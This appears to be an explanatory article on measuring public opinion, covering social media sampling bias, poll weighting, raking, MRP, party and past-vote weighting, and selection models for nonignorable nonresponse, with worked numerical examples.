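The political balance of what people see can shift even when ordinary users' posts show no such change. Angermaier and colleagues found that, in the months before the 2024 US election, impressions per tweet rose about 2.5-fold for the retweeted accounts' tweets linking to right-leaning news outlets. Impressions for their tweets linking to left-leaning outlets started higher but stayed flat. The random users' posts showed no comparable rise. The data can't show whether the rise came from a change in the ranking system, advertising or greater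 enthusiasm among Trump's supporters.

### What the researcher's search finds

A search limited to explicitly political pages can miss much of the political discussion on a platform. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that news outlets published 43.7% of the political posts in its dataset and nonpolitical pages published 30.8%, so such a search would have found at most about a quarter of the political posts.

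Results also depend on how a study defines a political post. Pew's study of political tweets counted a tweet as political if it mentioned national politicians, parties, institutions or acts such as voting. A tweet about abortion or taxes that mentioned none of these did not count, and the method could also miss sarcasm and memes.

Privacy settings also generally limit researchers to public posts, and many choose Twitter because its posts are public, according to *Why Social Media Data Don’t Tell Us Very Much About Public Opinion*, an article from the Norwegian university NTNU. The article adds that politicians and journalists are heavily overrepresented on Twitter.

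Some of the posts that a search finds come from bots, which are accounts run by software rather than by a citizen. The share of such posts is very uncertain. Wojcik and Hughes found that 25% of the most active tenth of Twitter users had let automated tools post for them, compared with 15% of other users. But these users were people who had answered a survey, so the figures don't cover bots. Researchers who collect posts directly have to infer from an account's behavior whether a person runs it. They can mistake a very active person for a bot or miss a bot that posts like a person, and AI-written text makes the two harder to distinguish.

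### What readers conclude about everyone else

Far more people read political posts than write them. In 2024, 74% of X users said at least some of what they saw there was political, according to America's Newspapers' *News and politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram*, a summary of Pew's findings. Only 14% said they posted any political content. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a preprint by Oswald and four colleagues, calls this difference the production–consumption gap.

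People who read about politics on social media may be less political than average. NatCen's *Politics and social media* reports that social media is the main source of political news for 27% of people in Britain. Of these, 47% have little or no interest in politics, compared with 30% of people who rely on other sources. They are also slightly less likely to hold views at the far left or right (26% compared with 32%). They are much younger, which may explain part of the difference.

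There is some evidence that feeds mislead these readers. Oswald and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues showing that people overestimate how many users post harmful content. In *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, a summary of the preprint, Iyer (2025) explains that readers also tend to perceive more moral outrage in posts than their authors express. Readers who treat the posts as typical of the public will think other people are angrier and more extreme than they really are.

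Politicians and journalists can also mistake social media reaction for public opinion. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) describes how social media users almost unanimously condemned Virginia's governor, Ralph Northam, in 2019 after a racist photo linked to him appeared online, and how leading politicians demanded his resignation. A poll then found much more support for his staying in office than the online reaction suggested, especially among Black Virginians. NatCen notes that journalists have increasingly used Twitter to gauge public reaction since Britain's 2010 election. This exposes them to the same distortion, though NatCen's observation doesn't show how far their judgments are wrong.

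Distrust of social media and exposure to opposing views only partly protect users from misjudging public opinion. Among people in Britain who get most of their political news from social media, only 53% consider it reliable, and 43% often come across views they disagree with. Someone can distrust the news in a feed and still overestimate how many people share the opinions in it, and seeing both sides doesn't help much if only the most committed people on each side are posting.

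A false impression of the majority can also discourage people from posting. According to the spiral of silence theory, people who think they are in a minority keep quiet, which makes their opinion look even rarer. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 439 survey responses from members of twelve political and social communities on Reddit. People who thought most members disagreed with them stayed silent 72% of the time and were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority.

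In r/politics, a large Reddit community for US political news, 74.4% of shared links went to liberal-leaning sources, but only 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. This gap is weaker evidence for the spiral of silence, because people can share an article without agreeing with the outlet's politics.

The Reddit experiment found a partly opposite pattern. Among participants who commented at all, those who saw a larger gap between their own views and the group's wrote more. The two results are not directly comparable because Zhao and colleagues measured people's reported willingness to post, while Oswald and colleagues counted actual comments. Both could be true if most people who feel outnumbered stay silent but a few determined people argue more.

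## How does weighting correct an unbalanced sample?

Unlike a researcher who collects social media posts, a pollster can ask respondents for their age and education and then weight the sample to match a census.

### A poll with too many graduates

Suppose 60% of the public have no college degree and 40% have one. Graduates answer polls more readily, so a sample of 1,000 contains 400 people without a degree and 600 graduates. If 40% of people without a degree and 60% of graduates support a proposed law, true support is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 60%, or 48%, but the raw sample shows 52%.

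To correct an unbalanced sample, the pollster weights each respondent by their group's share of the public divided by its share of the sample.

| | Share of public | Respondents | Weight | Supporters | Weighted supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 60% | 400 | 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 | 160 | 240 |
| Degree | 40% | 600 | 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 | 360 | 240 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | – | 520 | 480 |

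The weighted estimate is 48%, which is correct. This simplest kind of weighting is called poststratification. After the interviews, the pollster sorts respondents into groups, or cells, and weights each cell to match its known share of the population.

### The price in precision

In the weighted sample, 400 people determine 60% of the result, so chance differences among those 400 matter more than before. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish proposed a formula for the loss:

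effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (400 × 1.5² + 600 × (2/3)²), or about 857. The weighted poll is as precise as a simple random sample of 857 people, and its margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.3 points. Unlike Meng's bias-adjusted effective sample size, this figure reflects only random variation, not bias.

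Pollsters often report the same loss as a design effect. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* (Zipf and Valliant, 2025) defines this as the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under simple random sampling. Here the design effect is 1,000/857, or about 1.17.

Kish's formula overstates the loss of precision when the weighting variable predicts opinion, as Little and Vartivarian (2005) explain in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* Poststratification fixes the shares of graduates and nongraduates, so only variation within the two groups contributes to sampling error. Accounting for this raises the effective sample size in the example from 857 to about 890. If support were 10% among people without a degree and 90% among graduates, the weighted poll would be as precise as a simple random sample of about 2,300, more than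 twice the number of people interviewed.

### Raking

Pollsters usually need to match a sample to the population on several traits at once. They may know how many people have a degree and how many are under 50, but not how many are both. Raking, which goes back to a 1940 paper by Deming and Stephan, needs only the separate totals. The pollster adjusts the weights to match the first trait, then the second, and repeats until both match.

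Suppose 60% of the public has no degree and half is under 50, but only 300 of the 1,000 respondents are under 50. The weighted sample should then contain 600 people without a degree and 500 people under 50.

| | Respondents | After matching education | After matching age | After further cycles | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree, under 50 | 100 | 150 | 265 | 276 | 2.76 |
| No degree, 50 or over | 300 | 450 | 314 | 324 | 1.08 |
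| Degree, under 50 | 200 | 133 | 235 | 224 | 1.12 |
| Degree, 50 or over | 400 | 267 | 186 | 176 | 0.44 |
| All without a degree | 400 | 600 | 579 | 600 | – |
| All under 50 | 300 | 283 | 500 | 500 | – |

The first adjustment multiplies the weight of each person without a degree by 1.5 and each graduate's weight by 0.67. Education now matches, but the weighted sample has only 283 people under 50 instead of 500. The second adjustment multiplies their weights by 500/283 and those of older people by 500/717. This corrects the age split but reduces the number of people without a degree from 600 to 579. Each further cycle makes a smaller correction, and after two or three the totals are within one person of their targets.

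Raking does not guarantee the right number in each cell. The final table has 276 young people without a degree, but the public might contain 330 per 1,000. If their opinions were unusual, the estimate would be wrong even though both totals matched. Pollsters reduce this risk by setting targets for combinations of traits. In its 2026 postal survey, Pew Research Center matched education within age groups, within racial and ethnic groups, and among men and women separately. It used twelve sets of targets in all, including type of telephone and whether people live in a metropolitan area.

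### Why pollsters trim weights and limit variables

Young people without a degree received a weight of 2.76 because the sample contained so few of them. Real surveys can produce far larger weights. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, raked a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men, and many of the weights exceeded 30. In a poll of 1,000, one person with a weight of 30 could move the result by 3 points by changing their answer.

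Pollsters therefore trim the weights, usually by setting a maximum and a minimum. Pew Research Center trims at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Trimming makes the estimate steadier but undoes some of the correction. If the pollster in the example capped weights at 2, the 100 young people without a degree would count as 200 instead of 276, and the weighted sample would still have too few of them.

Each additional weighting variable also tends to make the weights more unequal. Suppose opinion on the law doesn't depend on age once education is taken into account. Adding age to the weighting then leaves the estimate at 48%, but by Kish's formula the effective sample size falls from 857 to about 695, the equivalent of losing about 162 interviews.

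The loss of precision is often smaller in practice. *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, a 2026 article in Strength In Numbers, a newsletter that commissions its own polls, tested a finer set of party categories as weighting targets. The design effect rose from about 1.04 to 1.15, which widened the margin of error by about 5%.

Another drawback of the new targets was that they came from a survey with its own margin of error. Pew's estimate that 19% of adults are independents who lean Democratic could be off by about two points either way, and that error carries over to any poll weighted to match the estimate. Including error in the targets, the margin of error for the Democrats' lead was about 2.9 points with three party categories and 3.4 with five.

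### When does a weighting variable help?

A variable can reduce bias only if it is related both to who answers and to what they think. If graduates and nongraduates had answered at the same rate, the sample would already have been 60% nongraduates and every weight would have been 1. If both groups had supported the law equally, changing their shares would not have changed the estimate. Little and Vartivarian set out the four possibilities:

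| | Unrelated to opinion | Related to opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to answering | Little effect | Bias unchanged, less random error |
| Related to answering | Bias unchanged, more random error | Less bias, and less random error if the relationship with opinion is strong |

They conclude that pollsters should look first for variables that predict opinion, and only second for variables that predict whether people respond. But a survey with many questions normally uses one set of weights for all of them, and a variable that improves the estimate for one question may only add random error to another. A variable can also become important when a country's politics change, as education did in the United States in 2016.

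Kennedy and colleagues (2018), who investigated that year's polls for a committee of AAPOR, compared the vote by education in two elections. In 2012, the least and the most educated voters both strongly favored Barack Obama, while those in between were roughly evenly split. In 2016, support for Hillary Clinton rose fairly steadily with education. Polls had too many highly educated people in both years. The following invented figures show why this did so much more harm in the second:

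| Education | Share of voters | Share of sample | Democratic support, 2012 pattern | Democratic support, 2016 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| High | 30% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| True result | – | – | 57% | 49% |
| Unweighted poll | – | – | 57% | 53% |

In 2012, highly educated and less educated voters voted alike, so the surplus of highly educated respondents in a sample made up for the shortage of less educated ones. A pollster who did not weight by education would have noticed no problem until that pattern changed.

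Many state pollsters did not weight on education in 2016. Among final polls from the last two weeks of the campaign, 18% in Michigan, 27% in Wisconsin and 33% in Pennsylvania did so, compared with 52% of national polls. The true shares may be a little higher, because the committee assumed that polls with no information on their weighting had left education out. Many state pollsters drew their samples from voter files, which record age, gender and voting history but not education, and some didn't ask respondents about their education. In two automated telephone polls in Michigan, 48% and 53% of respondents were reported to be college graduates, compared with 38% of voters in the Census Bureau's survey.

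The University of New Hampshire was one of two pollsters that later reweighted their data. Its final poll had Clinton 11 points ahead in the state, which she won by 0.4 points. With education added to the weighting, the poll showed a tie. Its director, Andrew Smith, explained that education had never made a difference before and that he preferred to use as few weights as possible. That had been a defensible policy, because unnecessary weights can make estimates less precise.

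In Michigan, which Clinton narrowly lost, the same change cut her lead in a Michigan State University poll from 17 points to 10. Most of the poll's interviews took place before mid-October, so even a perfectly balanced sample would have missed any later movement toward Donald Trump. Education was one of several causes of that year's errors.

### Multilevel regression and poststratification

The more traits a pollster combines, the more alike the people in each cell are, and the more plausible it is that those who answered resemble those who didn't. But the cells also become smaller. *Introduction to MRP*, an online tutorial, divides Americans by state, age, gender, ethnicity and education, which produces 50 × 6 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 12,000 cells. A survey of 5,000 people must leave most of these cells empty, and weighting can't correct for an empty cell because it has no respondents to weight.

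MRP replaces the answers observed in each cell with a prediction. The tutorial uses it to estimate support for letting employers exclude abortion from their insurance plans:

1. Fit a multilevel regression to the 5,000 answers. This estimates how support varies with each trait, and with some combinations of traits, such as education and age.
2. Use the fitted model to predict support in all 12,000 cells, including those with no respondents.
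3. Multiply each prediction by the number of people in that cell according to the census, add up the results and divide by the total population. One cell, for example, contains 23,948 white men in Alabama who are aged 18 to 29 and did not finish high school.

The third step is poststratification again. The first example had only two cells, and the calculation was (60 × 40% + 40 × 60%)/100 = 48%. To estimate opinion in a single state, the pollster adds up only that state's cells.

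The multilevel model does its main work in groups with few respondents. Suppose a survey includes only ten Hispanic people and none of them supports the proposal. An ordinary regression with a separate term for each ethnic group would conclude that no Hispanic person does. A multilevel model instead moves the estimate toward the average of the other groups, a process called partial pooling. In simplified form:

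estimate = (n × group's own average + k × average of all groups) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of respondents in the group, and k is a number derived from the data that is large when groups tend to be alike and small when they differ greatly. Suppose k were 20, average support were 45%, and the sample had 10 Hispanic respondents, none of them supporters. The estimate for Hispanic people would be (10 × 0% + 20 × 45%)/30 = 30%. With 200 Hispanic respondents and no supporters among them, it would be about 4%. With no Hispanic respondents, it would be 45%.

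The tutorial's model includes each state's region and its Republican vote share in the previous presidential election, so estimates for states with few respondents can draw on data from similar states. Its estimate for Vermont relies mostly on Vermont's own respondents if there are enough of them, and otherwise on the pattern across states by region and past vote.

MRP requires the size of every cell, so it can normally use only traits that appear in both the survey and the census. The survey in the tutorial asked about religion, but the model had to leave it out because the census data did not include it. Partial pooling can also smooth away real differences between groups.

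Giordano and colleagues compared MRP with raking on the Twitter survey, which had asked women whether they kept their surname when they married. In the raw data, 46% had. Raking reduced this to 26% and MRP to 29%. The MRP estimate had a smaller standard error, about 1.6 points compared with 2.1 for raking. But MRP left the sample unbalanced on the combination of education and decade of marriage, which raking happened to match. Without an official count of surnames, they could not check which estimate was closer to the true figure.

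### The Xbox study

The best-known demonstration of MRP used the 2012 Xbox survey. Researchers later used part of that survey as evidence that the swing after the first presidential debate was largely false. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) analyzed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people over the campaign's last 45 days. The sample was 93% male and mostly under 30, while men made up 47% of the electorate and people under 30 made up 19%. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney.

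Wang and colleagues divided voters into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The census doesn't record party or past votes, so they took the size of each cell from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. After the adjustment, the estimate for the day before the election was within 0.6 points of Obama's actual 52% share of the two-party vote. The average error across the 50 states and the District of Columbia was 2.5 points.

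The adjusted Xbox estimates were also close to the 2012 exit poll for people who seldom play video games. Among women aged 65 and over, Obama's share of the two-party vote was 49.5% in the adjusted Xbox data and 48.5% in the exit poll.

Three features of the study helped. Party, ideology and past vote predict a person's vote so well that little disagreement remains within a cell. A young Republican man who voted for John McCain in 2008 will probably vote much like others like him, whether or not he owns an Xbox. The sample was also so large that the 7% who were women numbered roughly 24,000. Finally, the 2012 electorate was similar enough to the 2008 electorate for the 2008 exit polls to serve as a guide.

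The success is less conclusive than a forecast published in advance would have been, because Wang and colleagues wrote their paper after the election. They used only data that would have been available beforehand, but they knew the result when they chose their model. Few pollsters could copy the study. Lauderdale, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *Model-Based Pre-Election Polling for National and Sub-National Outcomes*, point out that the Xbox data averaged 15,000 interviews per state. With that many, estimating opinion in one state required little information from other states, although combining information across states is what MRP does best.

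### Estimating 650 constituencies at once

British elections are a harder test of borrowing. Polling 1,000 people in each of the 650 parliamentary constituencies would take 650,000 interviews. The usual shortcut was uniform national swing, which adds the national change in each party's vote share to its previous result in every constituency. It fails when a party gains in some kinds of places and loses in others.

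Lauderdale and colleagues estimated how each type of voter would vote, how likely each type was to turn out, and how many people of each type lived in each constituency. They based their turnout estimates on surveys from the previous election, because people exaggerate their intention to vote and nonvoters are less likely to take part in polls.

The estimates that Lauderdale and colleagues published before the June 2017 election initially surprised many people. When *The Times* reported that the Conservatives would probably lose their majority, the pound immediately fell by half a percent. The Conservatives did lose their majority, and the final model's estimate of their lead over Labour was off by only 0.9 points. The model also correctly predicted that Labour would win Canterbury and Kensington, which the Conservatives had held for decades. The researchers acknowledge that an accurate national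 estimate in one election may be luck, but the pattern of gains and losses across hundreds of seats is stronger evidence.

By 2024 many companies were using MRP. According to *Election prediction models*, a comparison written days after that year's election, all 13 models that made seat-by-seat predictions overstated Labour's total, with forecasts ranging from 418 to 516 seats. Labour won 411, or 412 counting the Speaker. The three least accurate models all used MRP, though some of the others did not.

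One of those three came from the polling firm Survation. Hanretty (2024), in *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem*, reports that its model predicted 470 Labour seats, with a 95% range of 439 to 500, and 68 Conservative seats, when the Conservatives actually won 121. To find out why, Hanretty reweighted the survey data to match each party's true national vote share and ran the model again, which then predicted 406 Labour seats and 113 Conservative ones.

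The model distributed votes among constituencies fairly well, but it put Labour's national share at 40.7% when the party won 34.7%. Changing the rules for deciding who would vote, or using only the latest interviews, made almost no difference to this error. Hanretty tentatively concludes that the problem was in the national vote shares. The 95% range was too narrow because it did not allow for a sample that leaned toward Labour even after adjustment.

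Uniform national swing, applied to the same survey, had a typical error of 7.6 points in a party's constituency vote share, compared with 5.6 for MRP. It would have predicted 379 Labour seats, which is closer to the true number than MRP's prediction, but this was because two errors partly canceled out, since it would also have given the Conservatives 195 seats.

YouGov's MRP did better, predicting 431 Labour seats and the right winner in 92% of constituencies. YouGov (2024) partly credits a step it calls unwinding. Partial pooling draws constituency estimates toward the average, so MRP tends to underestimate a party where it is strong and overestimate it where it is weak. Unwinding spreads the predictions out again until they vary as much as results did in past elections. Hanretty objects that this may improve the seat total while hiding a flawed sample. Both can be right, because YouGov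 also overstated Labour's national share by about four points.

### What all these methods assume

Poststratification, raking and MRP can correct the mix of people in a sample, but their estimates of what each kind of person thinks come only from those who answered. All three assume that nonresponse is ignorable, meaning that respondents hold the same views as the nonrespondents they stand in for. The sample must also include people from every important part of the population, or at least people similar enough for a model to produce reasonable estimates for the missing groups.

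In the example with too many graduates, weighting worked because the 400 respondents without a degree supported the law at the same rate as all people without one. Suppose instead that 40% of those respondents supported it but only 35% of all people without a degree did. True support would be 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 60%, or 45%, but the weighted poll would still show 48%. The weighted sample would match the census on education, and pollsters could not detect the error from their data.

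The error can be much larger than three points. In *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, Metrick and Wang (2026) applied MRP to the 2020 and 2024 Cooperative Election Studies using respondents' demographic traits. They underestimated the Republican vote share by an average of 16 to 18 points per congressional district, mainly because Republicans were less likely to be in the sample than Democrats with the same traits.

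## What can be done when respondents differ from nonrespondents within every group?

A sample can match the population on every demographic variable and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat are tied, and in every group of voters the Republican's supporters are roughly 15% less likely than the Democrat's to answer a poll:

| | Share of voters | Share of sample | Republican support, all voters | Republican support, respondents |
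|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree, under 50 | 30% | 30% | 50% | 46% |
| No degree, 50 or over | 30% | 30% | 60% | 56% |
| Degree, under 50 | 20% | 20% | 35% | 31% |
| Degree, 50 or over | 20% | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 50% | 46% |

Each group already has its correct share of the sample, so every weight is 1 and the weighted poll still shows the Republican losing by 8 points. To correct it, the pollster needs to know something about the respondents besides their demographic traits.

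### Weighting by party and past vote

The most common remedy is political weighting, which makes the sample match the population's party affiliations or its votes in an earlier election. Suppose the two parties also tied at the last election, and 90% of each party's voters are staying with it while the other 10% are switching. Of the poll's 1,000 respondents, 450 say they voted Republican last time and 550 say they voted Democratic. The Republican has the support of 405 people in the first group and 55 in the second, or 46% of the sample. Because the last election was a tie, the pollster weights the first group by 500/450 and the second by 500/550, so that each counts as 500 people. The Republican's support becomes 450 plus 50 out of 1,000, or 50%.

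Adjusting for past vote works if the past Republican voters who answer think like those who don't, and likewise for past Democratic voters. This is more plausible for people who voted the same way than for people who only share an age and education. In a comment on *Survey Statistics* (2025), a post on his blog, Gelman cites research showing that the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll would have been much more accurate if the editors had adjusted for how respondents said they had voted in the previous election.

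Most American pollsters nevertheless avoided political weighting for decades. In a message published on the polling blog Mystery Pollster (2005), Scott Keeter of Pew Research Center warned of the "perils of weighting party ID to an arbitrary parameter." Party affiliation is partly an opinion, so it can change as other opinions do. If people really are leaving a party, a pollster who holds its share constant hides the change.

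Keeter's organization, Pew, has since changed its practice. Keeter and Kennedy (2026), in *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote*, report that almost 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted on party affiliation or on reported vote in an earlier election. They call the practice controversial but conclude that it has made polls modestly more accurate. In *FAQs about political weighting in polling and its limitations*, a chapter of the same review, they acknowledge good arguments against it, many of which Pew used to make, but now give more importance to the steep fall in response rates and the growing difference between the parties' supporters in willingness to answer. Some pollsters still disagree. Fox News weights its poll on traits such as age, race and education but not on party.

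### Choosing a party target

No census records party affiliation, so pollsters who weight by party have to take their target from another survey, often Pew's annual postal survey. That target can go out of date. Morris reports that nonvoters in Pew's survey leaned Republican by 4 points in 2024 and Democratic by 12 in 2026.

Strength In Numbers tested how much the choice of target changed the results of its own polls from May to July 2026. With a target averaged over the previous three years, Democrats led by 7.1 points in the race for Congress. Using Pew's 2026 figures raised the lead to 7.9 points. Counting independents who leaned toward a party as members of it raised the lead to 8.7, and treating them as separate groups raised it to 9.2. All of these choices are defensible, but the leads differ by up to 2.1 points.

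The newsletter also reweighted the Cooperative Election Study and compared Trump's share of the two-party vote with the result:

| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic weights only | 41.9% | 43.2% |
| Party added, three groups | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| Party added, leaners as separate groups | 45.4% | 50.0% |
| Actual result | 47.7% | 50.7% |

Party weighting removed more than half of the error in both years. In 2020, the weighted estimates were still more than 2 points too low for Trump, no matter how finely the newsletter divided the parties.

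### Misremembered votes and changing loyalties

An election result gives a more reliable target than a survey does, but respondents may misremember or misreport how they voted, and weighting can then introduce an error into an accurate sample. Suppose a perfect sample has 500 past Republican voters and 500 past Democratic voters. The Republican narrowly won, and 40 of the Democratic voters now say they voted for the Republican. The pollster sees 540 Republican voters and 460 Democratic ones, so gives everyone who reports a Republican vote less weight. Current Republican support should be 50% but falls to about 47%, whichever party those 40 people now prefer.

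Pew Research Center reduces this risk by asking most of its panel members immediately after an election how they voted, and by checking official records to see whether they voted. It argues that older research, which found that weighting on past vote could do harm, may no longer apply. Telephone polls usually questioned people once, often long after the election, and respondents may have been embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they had backed the loser or not voted. Polls also did not consistently underrepresent Republicans before 2016, so the weighting had no such pattern to correct.

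When Pew added panelists' 2024 vote to its weighting, 182 of 184 estimates moved by 1 point or less. The change was small partly because Pew already weighted the panel by party, so other pollsters may see larger effects.

Weighting by past vote can also go wrong when voters' loyalties change. Before the 2026 midterms, pollsters feared that only Trump's most committed voters still admitted to having backed him, which would make this weighting overstate Republican support. To check, Morris used a fixed formula to predict each respondent's 2024 vote. Among people who said they had voted for Trump, average predicted support for him fell by only 0.4 points between May 2025 and August 2026, well within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the group's demographic and geographic make-up had not changed. But the formula relies on those traits, so it could miss a change in loyalty among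 people of the same age, education and region.

Voter-file records don't depend on respondents' memories because they come from election officials. They show whether someone voted, but not for whom, and in some states they also show party registration. Pew Research Center (2016) tested them using interviews with 2,424 registered voters before and after the 2014 congressional elections. Nearly all of its methods for identifying likely voters gave more accurate forecasts when they included official records of past voting. The records also have errors, such as outdated registrations and people matched to the wrong entry.

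### How much did past vote help in 2024?

Pasek, Mercer and colleagues reweighted 50 surveys from October and November 2024 for a chapter on past vote in the AAPOR task force's report, *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*. They estimate that the 2020 vote alone could account for 50% to more than 80% of the difference between the raw survey data and the 2024 results. A pollster could remove that much of the difference if they knew in advance how 2020 voters would behave in 2024, including who would stay home.

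A more realistic test gave a smaller gain. Weighting the surveys on demographics alone left an average error of 5.5 points in the Democrats' favor, and adding 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4. The demographics-only error was 5.1 points when surveys that had not asked about past vote were excluded, so adding past vote probably reduced the error by a little under 2 points.

Pollsters who used past vote had mixed results, and some who ignored it were about as accurate. Pasek and colleagues attribute this partly to how pollsters used past vote. Some chose their samples from people with a record of voting, some weighted on recalled vote, and others used past turnout to predict who would vote. Many people who voted in 2024 had not voted in 2020, and they were more Republican than pollsters expected. Samples selected or weighted to match the 2020 electorate underrepresented them.

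Political weighting also makes polls agree more closely. When the task force weighted the surveys to the same demographics and 2020 result, the surveys' estimates varied less. Close agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if pollsters had used different methods.

### The last electorate and the next one

A pollster can weight either all adults or only likely voters to match the past result. Among all adults, those who voted last time split as the official count shows, except that some voters have since died or moved away. But weighting likely voters to the same split assumes that both parties' past voters will turn out again at the same rate.

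Suppose that of 1,000 adults, 300 voted Republican last time, 300 voted Democratic and 400 did not vote. At the next election, 60% of the past Republican voters and 70% of the past Democratic voters turn out. Forty past nonvoters also vote, and they split evenly. If 90% of the returning voters from each party stay loyal and the rest switch to the other party, Democrats win 227 votes to 203, a lead of 5.6 points. A pollster who weighted the likely voters so that their past votes matched the tied result of the last election would show another tie.

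In *How our surveys work*, the magazine The Argument describes an approach that partly avoids this problem. The approach is to weight only the respondents who voted in 2024 to match that year's result and keep nonvoters at their share of the raw sample. However, nonvoters are less likely to answer polls, so that share may be too low.

Keeter (2026) reports in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that polls before the 2026 midterms generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Adjusting samples of likely voters to match the 2024 result could have caused this error, but so could other mistakes.

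### Varying the invitation at random

Weighting by party can't correct for differences between respondents and nonrespondents of the same party. According to *Reluctant Republicans?*, such differences caused the large errors that remained in some 2020 swing-state polls after the paper's adjustment for party. In *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, the political scientist Michael Bailey (2025) describes a way to look for these differences.

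Pollsters can use a randomized response instrument, which is a randomly assigned feature of the poll that changes people's chance of answering without changing their opinions. In 2022, for example, pollsters working for the *New York Times* offered $30 to a randomly chosen group of people in Wisconsin. A pollster can also make it easier to decline. Because the invitations are assigned at random, the two groups should hold the same opinions on average. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, willingness to answer is probably related to opinion.

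In the following invented example, 1,000 people receive each kind of invitation:

| | Respondents certain to vote | Other respondents | Share certain to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invitation | 480 | 160 | 75% |
| Invitation with an easy opt-out | 240 | 40 | 86% |

The opt-out halved the number of respondents who were certain to vote and cut the number of other respondents by three quarters. Reluctant respondents therefore seem less likely to vote, and people who ignored even the ordinary invitation may be less likely still.

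To estimate the true share, the pollster uses a selection model, which describes how the chance of answering depends on the opinion being measured. Bailey's model assumes that the opt-out reduces everyone's odds of answering by the same factor. The odds are the chance of answering divided by the chance of not answering.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in each group are certain to vote. Among them, 80% answered the ordinary invitation and 40% answered the other invitation, so their odds of answering fell from 4 to 2/3, a factor of six. Among the remaining 400, 40% answered the ordinary invitation and 10% answered the other, so their odds fell from 2/3 to 1/9, also a factor of six. Given these responses, the model estimates that 60% are certain to vote, because only that share satisfies the assumption that the two factors are equal. Pooling the raw answers would have given 78%.

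A wrong assumption can make the model's estimate less accurate than the ordinary poll. Suppose that 75% of people are certain to vote, and that 64% of certain voters and 64% of other people answered the ordinary invitation. The opt-out must then have reduced certain voters' odds of answering by a factor of 3.8 and other people's by a factor of 9.3, perhaps because it appealed most to people bored by politics. This explanation fits the table just as well, but if it is true, the ordinary poll is right and the model's estimate is 15 points too low.

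The statistician Sharon Lohr raised the same problem in comments described in *Survey Statistics* and showed that models with different assumptions could fit the same data perfectly. Kuriwaki, who worked on the study of vaccination surveys, supported more research on randomized instruments but warned that "no leverage comes for free." Bailey points out that ordinary weighting also makes a strong assumption, that nonresponse is ignorable. The selection model allows opinion to affect who answers, as long as the effect is the same for both invitations.

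### What Bailey found in 2019

Bailey tested the method in a March 2019 survey of 3,573 members of an Ipsos panel. Half were asked about politics in the usual way. The other half could choose to discuss politics, sports, movies or health, and those who did not choose politics counted as nonrespondents. Offering this choice cut the response rate from 61% to 22%.

In the raw data, 77% of respondents said they were absolutely certain to vote that November. Ordinary weighting lowered this to 75%, and the selection models lowered it to about 57%. The models' estimate is closer to typical midterm turnout, but this is only a rough check because people who say they are certain to vote don't always do so. Offering other topics may also have drawn away a larger share of people uninterested in politics than of other people, which would make the models overcorrect.

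For Trump's approval rating among all respondents, the model and ordinary weighting gave similar results. They differed much more within some groups:

| | Ordinary weighting | Selection model |
|---|---|---|
| White Midwesterners who approved of Trump | 43% | 58% |
| Republicans who supported the 2017 tax cuts | 64% | 48% |
| Republicans who opposed athletes kneeling during the anthem | 79% | 71% |
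| Democrats who opposed athletes kneeling during the anthem | 20% | 36% |

If the model is right, the Republicans who answered were more conservative than other Republicans, and the Democrats more liberal than other Democrats. On a question like kneeling, these errors can largely cancel out in the national figure. They can also make the parties look further apart than they are, which supports Cavari's finding that low response rates exaggerate political disagreement.

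The tax question also shows how party weighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose the public is half Republican and half Democratic, and the model's 48% is true Republican support for the tax cuts. 11% of Democrats support them, so true overall support is 29.5%. If a sample is 45% Republican and 64% of those Republicans support the cuts, the poll estimate is about 35%. Weighting the sample to half Republican raises the estimate to 37.5%, further from the truth, because it gives more weight to unusually conservative Republicans.

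The estimates for these groups are uncertain. Selection models have wider margins of error than ordinary weighting, even with about 1,500 respondents and an opt-out that strongly affected who answered. The survey also included only people who had already joined a panel, so the experiment could not detect bias caused by people refusing to join.

Pollsters can use selection models without randomizing invitations, but Bailey warns in *Designing Surveys to Account for Non-Ignorable Non-Response* that such models are often unreliable unless some variable affects whether people respond but not their opinions. One alternative is to use a measure of each respondent's general willingness to take part, such as an interviewer's rating of how cooperative they were. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) applied such a method to the 2024 American National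 Election Study. The estimates for some questions changed meaningfully, though this does not show that the new estimates are more accurate.

### Following up people who did not answer

A more direct approach is to draw a random sample of nonrespondents and make every effort to get their answers. Suppose 10% of people answer a poll, and 60% of those who answer support a law. If the pollster then gets answers from everyone in a random sample of the other 90%, and 45% of that sample support the law, the combined estimate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 45%, or 46.5%, and the only remaining sampling error comes from chance.

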